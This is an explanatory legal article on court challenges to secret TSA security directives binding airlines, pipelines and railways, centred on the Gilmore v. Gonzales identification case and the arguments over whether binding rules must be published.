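# Legal challenges to secret security directives that bind private parties

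## What a secret security directive is and how it binds

A secret security directive is a binding government instruction whose text, reasons, thresholds or existence the government withholds from the public, and sometimes from the person or company that must obey it. Most American examples come from transport. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which Congress created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, sends airlines, pipeline operators and railways mandatory orders called security directives, many of which outsiders are not allowed to read. Travellers and companies have challenged such orders in court since the early 2000s. In 2026, developers of artificial intelligence faced an unpublished order and an undisclosed review framework under different laws.

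In October 2004 Helen Chenoweth-Hage, a former Republican member of Congress from Idaho, tried to board a United Airlines flight from Boise to Reno. Airline staff selected her for extra screening, including a pat-down. Reason's *The Because-We-Said-So Skies* attributes the selection to her one-way ticket. She asked to read the regulation that authorised the search, but TSA's local security director, Julian Gonzales, refused to show it to her. When a newspaper columnist asked him why, he answered, "Because we don't have to," according to Secrecy News' *The Arrival of Secret Law* (2004). The rule was "sensitive security information", which is closed to the public. She declined the pat-down and drove the 420 miles to Reno.

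Chenoweth-Hage had asked only for the legal authority to search her in this way, not how TSA picked passengers for extra screening. Part of that authority was public. A 2002 regulation, still in force in eCFR's *Aircraft Operator Security*, requires airlines to refuse to carry anyone who does not consent to a search under the prescribed system. She could therefore have looked up the rule that she must accept a search or not fly, but not the instruction that made the search a pat-down. TSA had adopted that instruction in September, after bombers destroyed two Russian passenger planes, and by late November The Washington Times (2004) was quoting its wording on how screeners should touch breasts, genitals and buttocks.

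### What a government can withhold

The most obvious thing to keep secret about a rule is its text. After a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down in May 2021, TSA issued two directives to pipeline operators. The Department of Homeland Security shared the content of the first but withheld the second, issued on 19 July 2021. A spokesperson said that only people with a need to know would get it, according to Nextgov's *TSA’s New Cybersecurity Rules for Pipelines to Be Kept on Need-to-Know Basis* (2021). A commentary on the legal news site JD Supra attributed the difference to the specific cybersecurity practices in the second directive. The operators received the text because they had to carry it out, while the public had a press release in which TSA (2021) outlined the requirements: measures against ransomware and other known threats, a contingency and recovery plan, and a review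 of how each company had designed its cyber defences. Chenoweth-Hage was in a worse position than the pipeline companies because the pat-down rule was addressed to screeners, and the passenger being searched had no more right to see it than any other member of the public.

Secret directives can later become public. By January 2025, TSA had posted all of its pipeline cybersecurity directives online, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2025).

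A company can have the full text of an order and still not know what prompted it. Seven pipeline trade associations, among them GPA Midstream (2021), raised this problem in an August 2021 letter to TSA's Administrator, David Pekoske. Pekoske had told a Senate committee that further threat information was behind the directive's urgency and deadlines, but the affected companies had not seen that information. The government had offered a Secret-level briefing to a limited group of associations in Washington. The seven associations asked for briefings for every affected company and for more unclassified material that staff without clearances could use. Even with the text, some operators were guessing whether the directive covered their finance and personnel networks, and TSA had yet to answer a number of technical questions.

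A government may also keep secret the test that decides whom a rule covers. A passenger whom TSA selects for extra screening learns of the selection but not the criteria, which are secret by regulation. Pipeline operators face a milder form of this secrecy. The directives bind owners of pipelines that TSA has "designated", and the memorandum attached to TSA's *SD Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) notes that the agency has already notified all of them. An operator therefore knows that it is covered, but the notice need not disclose how TSA made the designation. Railways can work out their own status because recent rail directives cover, among others, carriers with annual operating revenues of $900 million or more and carriers of explosives or poisonous gases, as the federal appeals court in Chicago set out in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025).

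The last possibility is that the public does not know an order exists. The recipient must know about it to comply, so this secrecy usually depends on a nondisclosure order, which legally bars the recipient from revealing the underlying order's contents or existence. TSA's pipeline and rail directives are not secret in this way. The department announces them and publishes a notice once an oversight board has approved them, although one notice came about six months late. A rule hidden even from the person it binds could not guide that person's conduct. It could work only through someone else who has the text, such as a screener or an airline.

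### Two systems of secrecy

Sensitive Security Information (SSI) is unclassified information about transport security that US law bars from public release. Section 114(r) of title 49 of the U.S. Code requires the Administrator of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) to make regulations against disclosing information from the agency's security work if disclosure would unjustifiably invade personal privacy, reveal trade secrets or confidential business information, or be "detrimental to the security of transportation". This section overrides the Freedom of Information Act, the general statute on public access to federal records. It does not allow TSA to withhold information from a congressional committee authorized to have it, and officials may not use the SSI label to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

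The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* (2023), 49 C.F.R. part 1520, sets the working rules and lists sixteen categories of sensitive security information (SSI). One category covers security directives and any comments and guidance on them, while others cover threat information and the criteria for selecting passengers. A directive is therefore SSI unless the TSA Administrator decides to release it. In December 2021, TSA issued two cybersecurity directives to railways and a revised one to pipelines. The Department of Homeland Security's *Ratification of Security Directives* (2022) explained that the Administrator released the rail texts but left the pipeline text under SSI protection.

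Only a "covered person" with a "need to know" may have access. Airlines, airports and regulated surface-transport operators are covered, as are their employees and contractors, and so is a trade association that represents them and has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Being a passenger does not make someone a covered person. Staff who carry out security measures have a need to know, and so does a lawyer who advises a covered company on the requirements or represents it in proceedings about them. TSA may require a background check before granting access, and the department may further limit who can see particular information.

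A covered person who discloses SSI without permission risks a civil penalty and an order to retrieve the material. According to Secrecy News, the department's inspector general pointed out in 2004 that releasing SSI was not a prosecutable offence, after air marshals reported being threatened with arrest over leaks.

Classification is stricter than the SSI system. Only some executive officials can classify information. They mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage that disclosure could do to national security, and show it only to people who hold a security clearance and need to know it. *Secret, but not classified* (Winegar, 2006) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2005 that TSA's rules let anyone in the agency apply the SSI label, with no written guidance on when to do so. Congress responded in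 2006 by opening certain SSI to release after three years unless the Secretary of Homeland Security identified in writing a "rational reason" to keep it closed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Congress Imposes Limits on Sensitive Security Information*.

A regulated company receives sensitive security information (SSI) because of the business it is in, and its lawyers can read the information too, but being regulated does not give anyone clearance to read classified information. Both systems can apply to a single directive. In the summer of 2021, SSI rules let a pipeline operator read the measures TSA demanded, but the operator could not read the classified intelligence behind them.

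### From emergency finding to penalty

TSA issues its pipeline and rail directives under section 114(l)(2) of the same statute, headed "Emergency procedures". If the Administrator determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security", the Administrator must issue it without advance notice, public comment or the approval of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The word "emergency" appears only in the heading, not in the operative text, and in 2025 and 2026 courts took up whether a threat that lasts for years can qualify. The determination may itself rest on secret material. In April 2023, after an intelligence briefing, the Transportation Security Oversight Board advised TSA that a cybersecurity emergency existed, according to testimony published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2024).

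That board is the main check inside the government. It must ratify or disapprove a directive within 30 days of issue, and a directive lapses after at most 90 days unless the board ratifies it. Under section 115 of the U.S. Code, the board has seven members, all from the executive branch: the secretaries of Homeland Security, Transportation, Defense and the Treasury, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence, or their designees, and a presidential appointee who represents the National Security Council. The board must close its meetings to the public whenever it discusses classified information or SSI.

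The withheld pipeline directive of 2021 shows the sequence. TSA issued it on 19 July, and it took effect on 26 July. Without ratification it would have lapsed in late October. The board ratified it on 17 August, within the 30-day limit that it had missed by a week with the first pipeline directive, and the directive ran until July 2022. TSA replaced it with new versions in 2022, 2023 and 2024, each lasting about a year and again issued under the emergency procedure. In 2024 the board also authorised TSA to extend the current version past its expiry date without a fresh ratification, provided that the text stayed the same and the Administrator documented the need and notified the board. In a January 2026 statement, TSA (2026) still listed the requirements of the series as mandatory.

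A separate regulation governs security directives to airlines. TSA can amend an airline's security programme or issue a directive in response to a threat assessment (Congressional Research Service, 2004). According to the text FindLaw reproduces, an airline that receives a directive must acknowledge it orally, report how it is carrying out the measures, and comply by the deadline. If it cannot comply, it must propose alternatives for TSA to approve. It may submit comments, but these do not delay the directive, and it may show the directive only to people with an operational need to know. The responsible TSA official must include a brief statement of reasons with an emergency amendment to a security programme, but the regulation on directives does not require one.

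A company that fails to comply faces civil penalties, and part of the enforcement process is also secret. For violations in the previous 12 months, TSA withholds details such as the airport and the regulation at issue, though it may publish an airline's total violations and total proposed fines. If an accused party needs SSI to answer the charge, TSA has sole discretion over whether to provide it. Chenoweth-Hage, a traveller, paid no fine, but the rule affected her because others would not let her fly without the search.

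### The legal tests

Challengers rely mostly on the Constitution's guarantee of due process and on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them.

Due process means that the government must give fair notice and a fair chance to respond before it takes a person's liberty or property. Notice concerns whether people can find out what the law demands of them. John Gilmore, for example, sued over an airport identification rule that signs announced and TSA would not show him. The chance to respond concerns whether a person can contest the facts and reasons used against them, and to decide how much procedure that takes, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976 about a man whose disability benefits the government had stopped without a prior hearing. A judge weighs three factors:

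1. the private interest that the government's action affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take away that interest by mistake, and how far additional safeguards would reduce the risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and burden of those safeguards.

The factors have no fixed weights. For a pipeline company facing a penalty, the first factor would include the company's money and its control over its own systems. The second would be how likely TSA was to have misjudged the company's case, and whether an unclassified summary or a briefing for a cleared employee would help expose any error. The third would include the need to protect intelligence sources and to act quickly. The test fits decisions about particular people or companies. When an agency makes a rule for a whole industry, the Constitution ordinarily gives no individual right to a hearing, and protection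 comes from the APA instead.

Under the APA's notice-and-comment procedure, an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites written comments from anyone, considers them, and issues the final rule with an explanation. Agencies must follow this procedure for legislative rules, which create new binding obligations, unless they have good cause to skip it because it would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Congress may also write separate exemptions, as it did for TSA's emergency directives. TSA did use notice and comment for the permanent cybersecurity rules for surface transport that it proposed in November 2024, with an estimated cost to freight railways of about $100 million a year. It took comments until February 2025. The public cannot comment on a text it is not allowed to read, but in their 2021 letter the trade associations acknowledged that TSA might protect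 parts of a proposal as SSI and still consult the industry by other means.

Courts also set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The action must be reasonable and reasonably explained, but it need not be the best policy. If an agency's full explanation is classified, a court can consider only what the agency has disclosed, or it can read the rest privately, without the challenger, in what is called ex parte, in camera review. In *Grand Trunk*, TSA gave the judges classified material, but they relied only on the reasons printed in the directives.

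## The view that telling the bound party is enough

The government defends secret directives by arguing that due process entitles people to know what a rule requires in time to decide whether to comply, but not to see its text. On this view, it is enough for them to learn the requirement from a clerk or a sign. In the leading decision supporting this position, the court ruled against John Gilmore, who had tried to fly without showing identification.

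### Gilmore's attempts to fly

On 4 July 2002 Gilmore went to Oakland airport with a paper ticket for a Southwest Airlines flight to Baltimore-Washington. He was going to the capital to protest against the identification requirement. According to Judge Richard Paez (2006), in *Gilmore v. Gonzales*, a ticket clerk asked for his identification. He refused and asked whether the rule came from the government or from Southwest. The clerk was unsure but guessed that it came from the Federal Aviation Administration. The clerk told him he could choose to be searched at the gate instead, and issued a new boarding pass that marked him for a search. At the gate Gilmore again refused to show identification. One employee told him that the requirement was a government law, and a supervisor told him that it was airline policy. He left the airport.

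The same day, Gilmore tried to buy a ticket to Washington from United Airlines in San Francisco, where a sign at the counter said that passengers "must present identification upon initial check-in". The ticket agent told him he could not avoid the rule, but United's ground security chief then said he could fly without identification as a "selectee". He would have to walk through a metal detector, be scanned with a hand-held one, undergo a light pat-down, take off his shoes, and have his carry-on bag searched by hand and by machine. Gilmore would not let anyone search his bag by hand, so United would not let him fly.

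The security chief did not know which law imposed the requirement. Another member of United's security staff later told Gilmore that the requirement was in government security directives, which he could not disclose. He said the directives changed as often as weekly and differed between airports, and that the airline received them orally.

Gilmore sued two weeks later. He claimed violations of his rights to due process, to travel, to associate with others and to petition the government, and of the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches and seizures. In the district court, the government would not say whether a written order existed, who had issued it or what it required. Judge Susan Illston assumed that the directive existed, as Gilmore alleged, and dismissed the case in March 2004. Two months later, TSA published one sentence of the secret information, disclosing that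 its security rules required airlines to ask passengers for identification at check-in. TSA said it released this to help passengers get through the airport securely and efficiently.

### The request to argue the appeal in secret

Gilmore appealed, and in September 2004 the Justice Department asked to file both the relevant documents and its own opposing brief under seal. May Wong (2004) reported in *Justice wants airline ID case kept secret* that the department said the law on sensitive security information barred disclosure of what the case was about. Julie Hilden (2004) wrote in *Should the Government's Request to Close Court Proceedings Relating to Airline Anti-Terror* that the department also wanted the oral argument closed to the public. Hilden noted that courts very rarely close an appeal, because appeals deal with law and not disputed facts, but in this case the facts in question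 were about what the law said.

Gilmore objected that appeal judges should consider only what the lower court had before it, and that a party must be able to know the arguments it has to answer. A court official denied the department's request on 10 September, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group on Gilmore's side, welcomed the refusal as a defeat for secrecy. The department asked the court to reconsider. It warned that a public brief would leave out anything it would have filed under seal, and then filed one, according to *Legal Documents*, an archive of the case on the campaign site Papers, Please!

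Three judges heard the appeal on 8 December 2005. According to the Ninth Circuit's transcript of *Gilmore v Gonzales* (2005), Judge Stephen Trott asked why the government had played "cat and mouse" in the district court over what the rule was. The government's lawyer replied that the secrecy regulations bound government attorneys too. He added that people had complained of something Orwellian in the case, yet objected when the government offered to show the directive to "three impartial judges".

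The court ordered the government to file the material that day. Joshua Waldman (2005), who had argued the case for the department, sent it with a letter in which he wrote that neither Gilmore nor his lawyers had a "need to know". The order did not specify whether Gilmore's side could read the filing, and Waldman took it to mean that they could not. Two days later, Gilmore asked to see the material. On 20 December the judges amended their order so that only they could see it. The department had failed to get a sealed brief, but it had got the judges to read the directive privately. The U.S. government (2018) later cited the amended order when it asked the same court to accept classified documents privately in another appeal.

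### The ruling

The judges ruled unanimously against Gilmore on 26 January 2006. They first had to decide whether they had jurisdiction. A federal statute requires challenges to TSA "orders" to go straight to the appeals courts, so the question was whether a directive that Gilmore had never seen was an order. The judges read it and concluded that it was, because it required passengers to show identification or accept a closer search, set out TSA's definitive position and required airlines to comply immediately. Illston should therefore not have heard the case. The panel transferred it to itself instead of making Gilmore start again, because the policy affected millions of travellers.

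The court would consider only Gilmore's challenge to the identification rule at airports. He had also challenged the No-Fly list, computerised passenger screening, and identification checks on trains and buses, but neither the list nor the screening had kept him off a plane, and he had not tried to board a train or a bus.

On due process, Gilmore argued that a law he could not read was too vague to enforce. He relied on *Kolender v. Lawson*, a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California statute that required people loitering or wandering on the street to give the police "credible and reliable" identification but did not explain what would qualify. Paez answered that the California statute was a criminal law, whereas the airport rule did not expose anyone to prosecution and only barred people who refused to comply from commercial flights.

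Paez added that Gilmore had actual notice. Airline staff had told Gilmore that he must show identification or undergo the selectee search, and he had seen United's sign, so he knew the policy and how to comply with it. This satisfied a test from an earlier case, which requires that people have a reasonable opportunity to find out whether the law forbids their conduct, so that they can choose whether to obey. Paez did not say whether actual notice would have been enough if the rule had carried a criminal penalty.

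After reading the directive in private, the panel decided two further points that Gilmore had no means of contesting. In a footnote it held that the directive was sensitive security information, so TSA did not have to show it to him. Gilmore had also complained that the rule left airline staff free to do as they liked, but the judges replied that the directive set clear standards, gave staff detailed instructions and applied to every passenger. He could point to the contradictory answers he had received at two airports, but he could not dispute wording that only the judges and the government had seen.

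The panel also rejected Gilmore's right-to-travel claim, because the Constitution does not guarantee any particular form of transport. It followed *Miller v. Reed*, a 1999 decision in which the same court ruled against a man who had been refused a California driving licence because he would not give his social security number. The judges reasoned that Gilmore, like Miller, could still travel in other ways. But at the hearing, Gilmore's lawyer said that Amtrak, the national passenger railway, required identification and did not offer a search instead, and the government's lawyer acknowledged that Gilmore claimed a medical condition kept him from driving. The judges had already excluded trains and buses from the case, so they never examined how many of the alternatives he could use.

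Under the Fourth Amendment, a request for identification is not a seizure if a reasonable person would feel free to walk away, and Gilmore had walked away twice. The selectee search did count as a search, but the panel found it reasonable because it went no further than necessary to find weapons and explosives, and because passengers could avoid it by not flying. Gilmore's association and petition claims also failed, since he could have complied with the rule or reached Washington some other way.

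### The argument over Supreme Court review

In August 2006 Gilmore's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Burke, Wilcox and colleagues dropped most of his other claims and concentrated on secrecy. They asked whether the government may withhold a directive that applies to millions of people when it has already acknowledged the directive and its contents and has given no special reason for withholding it. They accepted that a real national security need could justify secrecy, but argued that no one had required the government to show one.

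Solicitor General Paul Clement, Keisler and colleagues replied for the government in the Supreme Court. In *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, they argued that due process accepts spoken as well as written notice, citing *Goss v. Lopez*, a 1975 case in which the Court allowed schools to tell pupils orally why they faced suspension. Gilmore knew of the rule before he left home, because he was travelling to protest against it.

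The government's lawyer had made the same point at the earlier hearing. He said that courts normally presume people know whatever is in the United States Code, but that this is a legal fiction, and Gilmore's actual notice was "one better". The argument has considerable merit, because very few passengers would look up a published identification rule, while a clerk who asks for identification reaches every passenger when they have to decide.

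Clement and colleagues also denied that the identification rule was the kind of law that due process requires the government to announce. Published statutes already barred Gilmore from hijacking aircraft, attacking the crew or carrying a concealed weapon on board. The identification check was a technique for catching people who broke those laws. They argued that citizens have a right to know that drug trafficking is a crime, but no right to see the profile that police use to pick out likely traffickers.

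Their general case for secrecy was that publishing security procedures helps people who want to get round them and harms everyone else who flies. A directive with detailed instructions for airline staff could show an attacker what staff look for and what they let pass. TSA therefore has to judge, item by item, whether disclosure would do more good than harm. It had released the check-in requirement because passengers who know about it come prepared.

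Airlines that must carry out a directive receive it even when the public does not, and judges can read it if someone sues, as they did here. These are real safeguards, but the United employee said that directives arrived orally, so in 2002 even an airline may not always have had a written text.

Gilmore's lawyers answered most of this within weeks. In *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, Burke, Wilcox and colleagues wrote that the notice cases concern people who are about to lose something, such as a school place or a public job, and who need to know why so that they can respond. Those cases do not address how a government must announce the rules that people have to follow. The distinction is sound, but it did not win the argument for Gilmore, because the Supreme Court had never decided whether an unpublished rule can bind the general public. On that question, the lawyers relied on the long English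 and American practice of publishing laws, and friend-of-the-court briefs supported them.

They also said that Gilmore wanted only the part of the directive that told passengers what to do, and that TSA could black out the rest. He was not asking for the No-Fly list, the criteria for suspecting passengers or any other security information.

That request exposes a weakness in the comparison with drug profiles. An innocent driver can obey the drug laws without knowing about the profile, but a passenger cannot comply with an identification rule without knowing about it. The comparison therefore works for the instructions to staff but not for the sentence addressed to passengers, the substance of which TSA had already made public.

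The government argued, partly on procedural grounds, that it had never confirmed the directive's full contents and that Gilmore had asked the lower courts to strike the rule down for lack of notice, not to order its release. His lawyers replied that he could hardly have challenged the secrecy of a document whose existence the government refused to confirm. As a result, no court weighed whether publishing the part of the directive that applied to passengers would make flying less safe. The appeals judges had relied on a regulation that treats every security directive as sensitive, whatever it contains.

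On 8 January 2007 the Supreme Court refused without comment to hear the case, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court won't KO airport ID policy* (2007). Such a refusal does not endorse the lower court's reasoning, but it left the 2006 ruling in place as precedent in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers. Appeals courts elsewhere were free to disagree, and Clement's office had observed that Gilmore could cite no other decision on whether TSA gave adequate notice of the rule.

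### Checking what an official says

Gilmore's experience at the airports suggests that oral notice can be unreliable. He heard the identification requirement described variously as an aviation agency rule, a government law, an airline policy and a secret directive. United's ticket agent and its security chief gave opposite answers to the most important question, whether he could fly without identification. The sign was also wrong because it omitted the option of being searched instead, but the judges counted it as part of his notice. His lawyer told them that most Americans would be "floored" to learn that they could fly without identification.

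TSA's own statements were also inconsistent. When the government filed its brief in November 2006, TSA stated on one page of its website that passengers without proper identification would face additional screening, and on another that photo identification was compulsory. Three days after the filing, TSA and the airlines told Thanksgiving travellers in a joint press release that they must have valid government photo identification to enter the checkpoint. Burke and colleagues argued that a government that may announce the law without publishing it is free to misstate it, since citizens have nothing to check the announcement against.

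Seeing the directive's text would mostly not have changed what happened to Gilmore, because he refused both to show identification and to let United search him. The Southwest gate may be an exception. According to Burke and colleagues, an employee there turned him away and gave his seat to someone else without offering a search, contrary to the directive. Clement's team responded that the ticket clerk had already told him he could be searched instead. Both accounts can be true, since Gilmore could have known about the search option but been unable to hold the gate staff to it without a document to show them.

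A passenger in that position can check an official's account of the rule only by asking another official. A court can verify it, and the 2006 opinion described the rule to the public more authoritatively than any airport sign. But the opinion came three and a half years after Gilmore's trip, and a court's description is of little use at the gate if TSA has since revised the directive. Actual notice would be easier to defend if the agency put the binding requirement in a single accurate public statement, which it could do without publishing its instructions to staff.

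The identification rule has since become stricter and more public. In June 2008 TSA began turning away passengers who wilfully refused to identify themselves, although people who had lost their documents could still fly if they helped officers verify who they were. Since 7 May 2025 it has required adults to show a driving licence that meets the federal REAL ID standard or another accepted document, such as a passport. Since 1 February 2026 a passenger without an accepted document has been able to pay $45 for TSA to try to confirm his or her identity, with no guarantee of getting through. Someone who wants to fly without being identified, as Gilmore did, can no longer opt for a closer search, so the choice that the judges called meaningful is now between identifying oneself and not flying.

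### From a passenger to a company facing a fine

A regulated company usually gets better notice than Gilmore did, because it receives the directive itself. If oral instructions were enough notice for Gilmore, a written order should be enough for the company.

The rest of the ruling is harder to apply to a company, because Paez stressed that Gilmore faced no penalty beyond missing his flights, whereas TSA can fine an operator that fails to comply. A court could still distinguish these civil fines from the criminal statute in *Kolender*, but fair notice can matter in civil cases too. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency findings against broadcasters, including a fine of about $1.24 million against ABC and its affiliates, because the broadcasters had not had fair notice of the standard. A company fined under an unclearly worded directive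 could make a similar argument.

A company also cannot avoid a directive as easily as a passenger can avoid a search. The judges upheld the search and rejected the right-to-travel claim partly because Gilmore could leave the airport. A pipeline operator would have to shut down or sell the pipeline to escape a directive.

Gilmore also had no dispute with TSA over facts particular to him, since the rule treated every passenger alike and he admitted refusing to comply. A company, by contrast, may want to argue that a secret threshold does not cover it, that its systems already met the requirement, or that the threat behind an urgent deadline did not apply to its network. Knowing what the directive requires does not give the company the facts it would need to make those arguments. *Gilmore* did not decide whether an agency could punish a company based on intelligence the company had never seen.

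## The view that binding rules must be published

In November 2006 three groups of organisations asked the Supreme Court to hear Gilmore's case. They objected to the premise of the ruling against him, that the government can bind people by a rule it describes but does not publish. They argued that an unpublished rule of general application cannot bind the public at all. Three American legal scholars, writing after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, took a more moderate position. They would let the government keep sensitive details secret, as long as the public knows the rule exists and can read as much of it as security allows.

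### An absolute right to the text

Dalglish and Leslie argued in *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* that the government may sometimes withhold the information behind a rule but never the rule's text. They gave the example of the convention that drafted the US Constitution. The delegates nailed the windows shut so that the public could not hear the debates, but the press later argued over the exact wording of the draft. Similarly, TSA could keep secret the intelligence that led it to ask passengers for identification, but it would have to publish the requirement. Without the text, a reporter can only repeat what officials say the rule is.

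Dalglish and Leslie drew support from related areas of law. The public has a right to attend criminal trials, which would mean little if spectators could not read the law the court was applying. Nobody can hold a copyright in the opinions of the Supreme Court, and in 1886 a Massachusetts court thought it could "hardly be contended" that a legislature might keep statutes from the public. Dalglish and Leslie acknowledged that the modern cases they relied on do not explicitly state a right to read the law. They suggested that judges had found the principle too basic to need stating, which may be true, but they were left without a modern holding to cite. They also quoted *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), in which the Supreme Court remarked that the Constitution is not itself a freedom of information act, a line the government could also have quoted.

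The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research group in Washington, relied on due process instead. In *Brief Amicus Curiae of the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, its lawyers Rotenberg and Siy argued that a secret rule is worse than a vague one. Someone facing a vague statute can read its words to a judge and compare them with what officials did, which is impossible when the rule is secret. A judge may read the secret rule privately, but then only the government can argue about what it means.

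Rotenberg and Siy imagined a ticket agent who refuses the search option to every passenger from one racial minority. The agent would tell these passengers that identification was compulsory, and they could not know that the directive offered a choice. The directive's clear standards had reassured the appeals judges, but an agent could still ignore those standards, and more than 160,000 people worked as ticket and reservation agents at the time. Rotenberg and Siy were right about the danger, but their example justifies less than they asked for, because one accurate public sentence about the search option would let a passenger spot the discrimination.

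Rotenberg and Siy went further and claimed that a secret rule governing the public violates due process even when publishing it would make transport less safe. That claim rules out weighing safety against publication, and it was hard to reconcile with how they handled an awkward precedent. In *Public Citizen v. FAA* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold parts of its rules on staffing and training. Rotenberg and Siy distinguished the case by arguing that those rules affected only internal agency practices. Yet the withheld instructions were tailored to individual airports and airlines, so private companies had to follow them. In 2006, then, the strict argument was mainly useful to passengers and much less so to a company that receives its own directive.

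### Panama Refining and the Federal Register

Both sides look back to the 1930s, when the federal government was making rules faster than it could track them. Dozens of agencies kept regulations in their files, and no central publication collected them. Erwin Griswold complained in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1934 that government officers themselves often did not know which regulations applied.

In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* (1935), a refining company sued to stop officials from enforcing parts of the Petroleum Code, a set of federal rules for the oil industry. An executive order had removed one of the disputed provisions, but no one involved, including the prosecutors and the lower courts, realised this until the case had reached the Supreme Court. Justice Benjamin Cardozo dissented from the result but deplored the administrative methods that had left people unsure what the law was. A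 few months earlier, the Court had dismissed a criminal case, *United States v. Smith*, after a similar discovery.

Congress passed the Federal Register Act later in 1935, creating a daily gazette for executive rules. Dalglish and Leslie argued that the secrecy system for transport security had returned the country to the time before the Act. The comparison is only partly fair. Nobody set out to hide the change to the Petroleum Code, and the change lifted an obligation instead of imposing one. The Court also did not hold that an unpublished rule is void. It struck down other oil controls because Congress had given the president too much discretion. TSA knows what its directives require and sends them to the airlines, but the passenger resembles the oil company of 1935 because he has to argue about a rule whose current wording he can't check.

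The act is also weaker than its history suggests. It requires publication of presidential proclamations and executive orders that have "general applicability and legal effect", but it lets the president decide which ones do. Only documents that prescribe a penalty must always be published. When Gilmore's lawyers invoked the act, Clement and colleagues replied for the government that the act did not cover this kind of document and that Gilmore had not raised it in the lower courts.

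Presidents can also avoid the act by giving an order another name. Manes (2018) pointed out in *Secret Law*, a study of secret rules in the executive branch, that presidents have issued unpublished national security directives almost since the act passed. The Justice Department considers these directives as binding as executive orders. According to congressional testimony that Manes cited, President George W. Bush's administration also secretly changed or revoked published executive orders, so for years the public and Congress were reading orders that the government no longer followed. This resembles *Panama Refining* more closely than the airline directive does, except that here the government knew the published text was out of date.

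### When an agency cannot enforce an unpublished rule

The best legal basis for the strict view is 5 U.S.C. 552(a)(1), the opening provision of the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. It requires agencies to publish certain material in the Federal Register even if no one requests it, including "substantive rules of general applicability" and statements of general policy. An agency may not use an unpublished rule of this kind to a person's disadvantage, except to the extent that the person has "actual and timely notice" of its terms.

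Suppose that an agency adopts a rule requiring all pipeline operators to cut off remote access by outside contractors, and never publishes it. Suppose also that no secrecy law applies. The outcome then depends on who is complaining:

- An operator that received the full text before the deadline has actual and timely notice. The agency can enforce the rule against it.
- An operator that the agency forgot to tell has a good defence to a fine.
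- A contractor that loses its access may never have seen the rule. It has a better argument than the notified operator, although it would still have to show that the lack of publication harmed it.

The exception therefore helps the government most against regulated companies, which usually receive the text. Manes observed that it also gives agencies little reason to publish, since they can notify only the people affected. The provision may not cover an order addressed to one named company, because such an order is not a rule of general applicability.

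It is less clear whether a passenger who has heard a clerk's summary has received the notice of the rule's terms that the statute requires. Rotenberg and Siy denied that the contradictory answers Gilmore got from airline staff were sufficient notice. Clement and colleagues thought it enough that someone at each airport had explained both options. Even on the government's account, Gilmore learned only what the staff chose to tell him. That might be enough for a one-sentence requirement, but it would not be for a directive with exceptions and deadlines.

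Courts have made the provision harder to use. In *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. DEA* (1994), the appeals court in Washington required challengers to show that the lack of notice had hurt them, for example because they would otherwise have acted differently. Gilmore would have struggled to show this because he refused the search at United. A traveller who would have accepted a search, but went home because a sign said identification was compulsory, would have a much better case.

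### Whether the secrecy laws override the duty to publish

The duty to publish rules under the Freedom of Information Act may not apply to security directives. The act exempts properly classified material from the whole section that contains this duty. The statute on Sensitive Security Information likewise applies "notwithstanding" the act, and Clement and colleagues relied on that word. They added that Gilmore had dropped his claim under the act in the district court, so the judges who ruled on his case never had to decide how the two laws interact.

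The third brief, Sobel, Hofmann and colleagues' *Amici Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation*, tried to answer this. The lawyers conceded that TSA may withhold some security information, but denied that Congress had meant such information to include rules for the public's conduct. The signatories included library associations, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which Gilmore had co-founded and on whose board he sat, and, as Aftergood (2006) noted in *Confronting Secret Law*, the Federation of American Scientists' project on government secrecy.

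Supporters of this view based part of their case on history. Before 1966 the disclosure law let agencies withhold records in the public interest or "for good cause", and a Senate committee complained that officials could find a reason to withhold almost anything. Congress replaced that law with the Freedom of Information Act, which courts soon read as a measure against "secret law". In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency could not use the exemption for internal deliberations to hide the legal interpretations it applied, because an agency that has adopted an interpretation is no longer deliberating about it.

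Sobel and colleagues wanted judges to read TSA's secrecy statute in the same spirit. Gilmore's own lawyers made a narrower argument about its wording. The statute covers "information obtained or developed" in security work, and they argued that a binding law is not information. Clement and colleagues cited a dictionary that defines information to include "an instruction". They also asked for the deference that courts then gave to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute it administers. The Supreme Court ended that general practice in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so a court today would have to decide for itself what "information" means. It might still give TSA latitude on whether disclosure would harm security, because Congress left that judgement to the agency's head.

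Since 2006, the broader argument made by Sobel and colleagues has lost support in the courts. Manes found that several lower courts had refused to apply the secret-law principle to classified records or to records protected by another statute. Those courts let agencies withhold a binding rule on the same terms as any other document. The cases concerned requests for records, not fines, but their reasoning would make it difficult to use section 552(a)(1) to challenge a classified directive.

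The government had supported its comparison with police profiles by citing cases that let agencies withhold their methods for catching offenders. Burke and colleagues pointed out that the same cases support disclosing rules that people are supposed to follow. In one of them, *Caplan v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1978), the judges distinguished investigators' methods from manuals that clarify an agency's law, which people need in order to comply. A single directive can contain both kinds of material.

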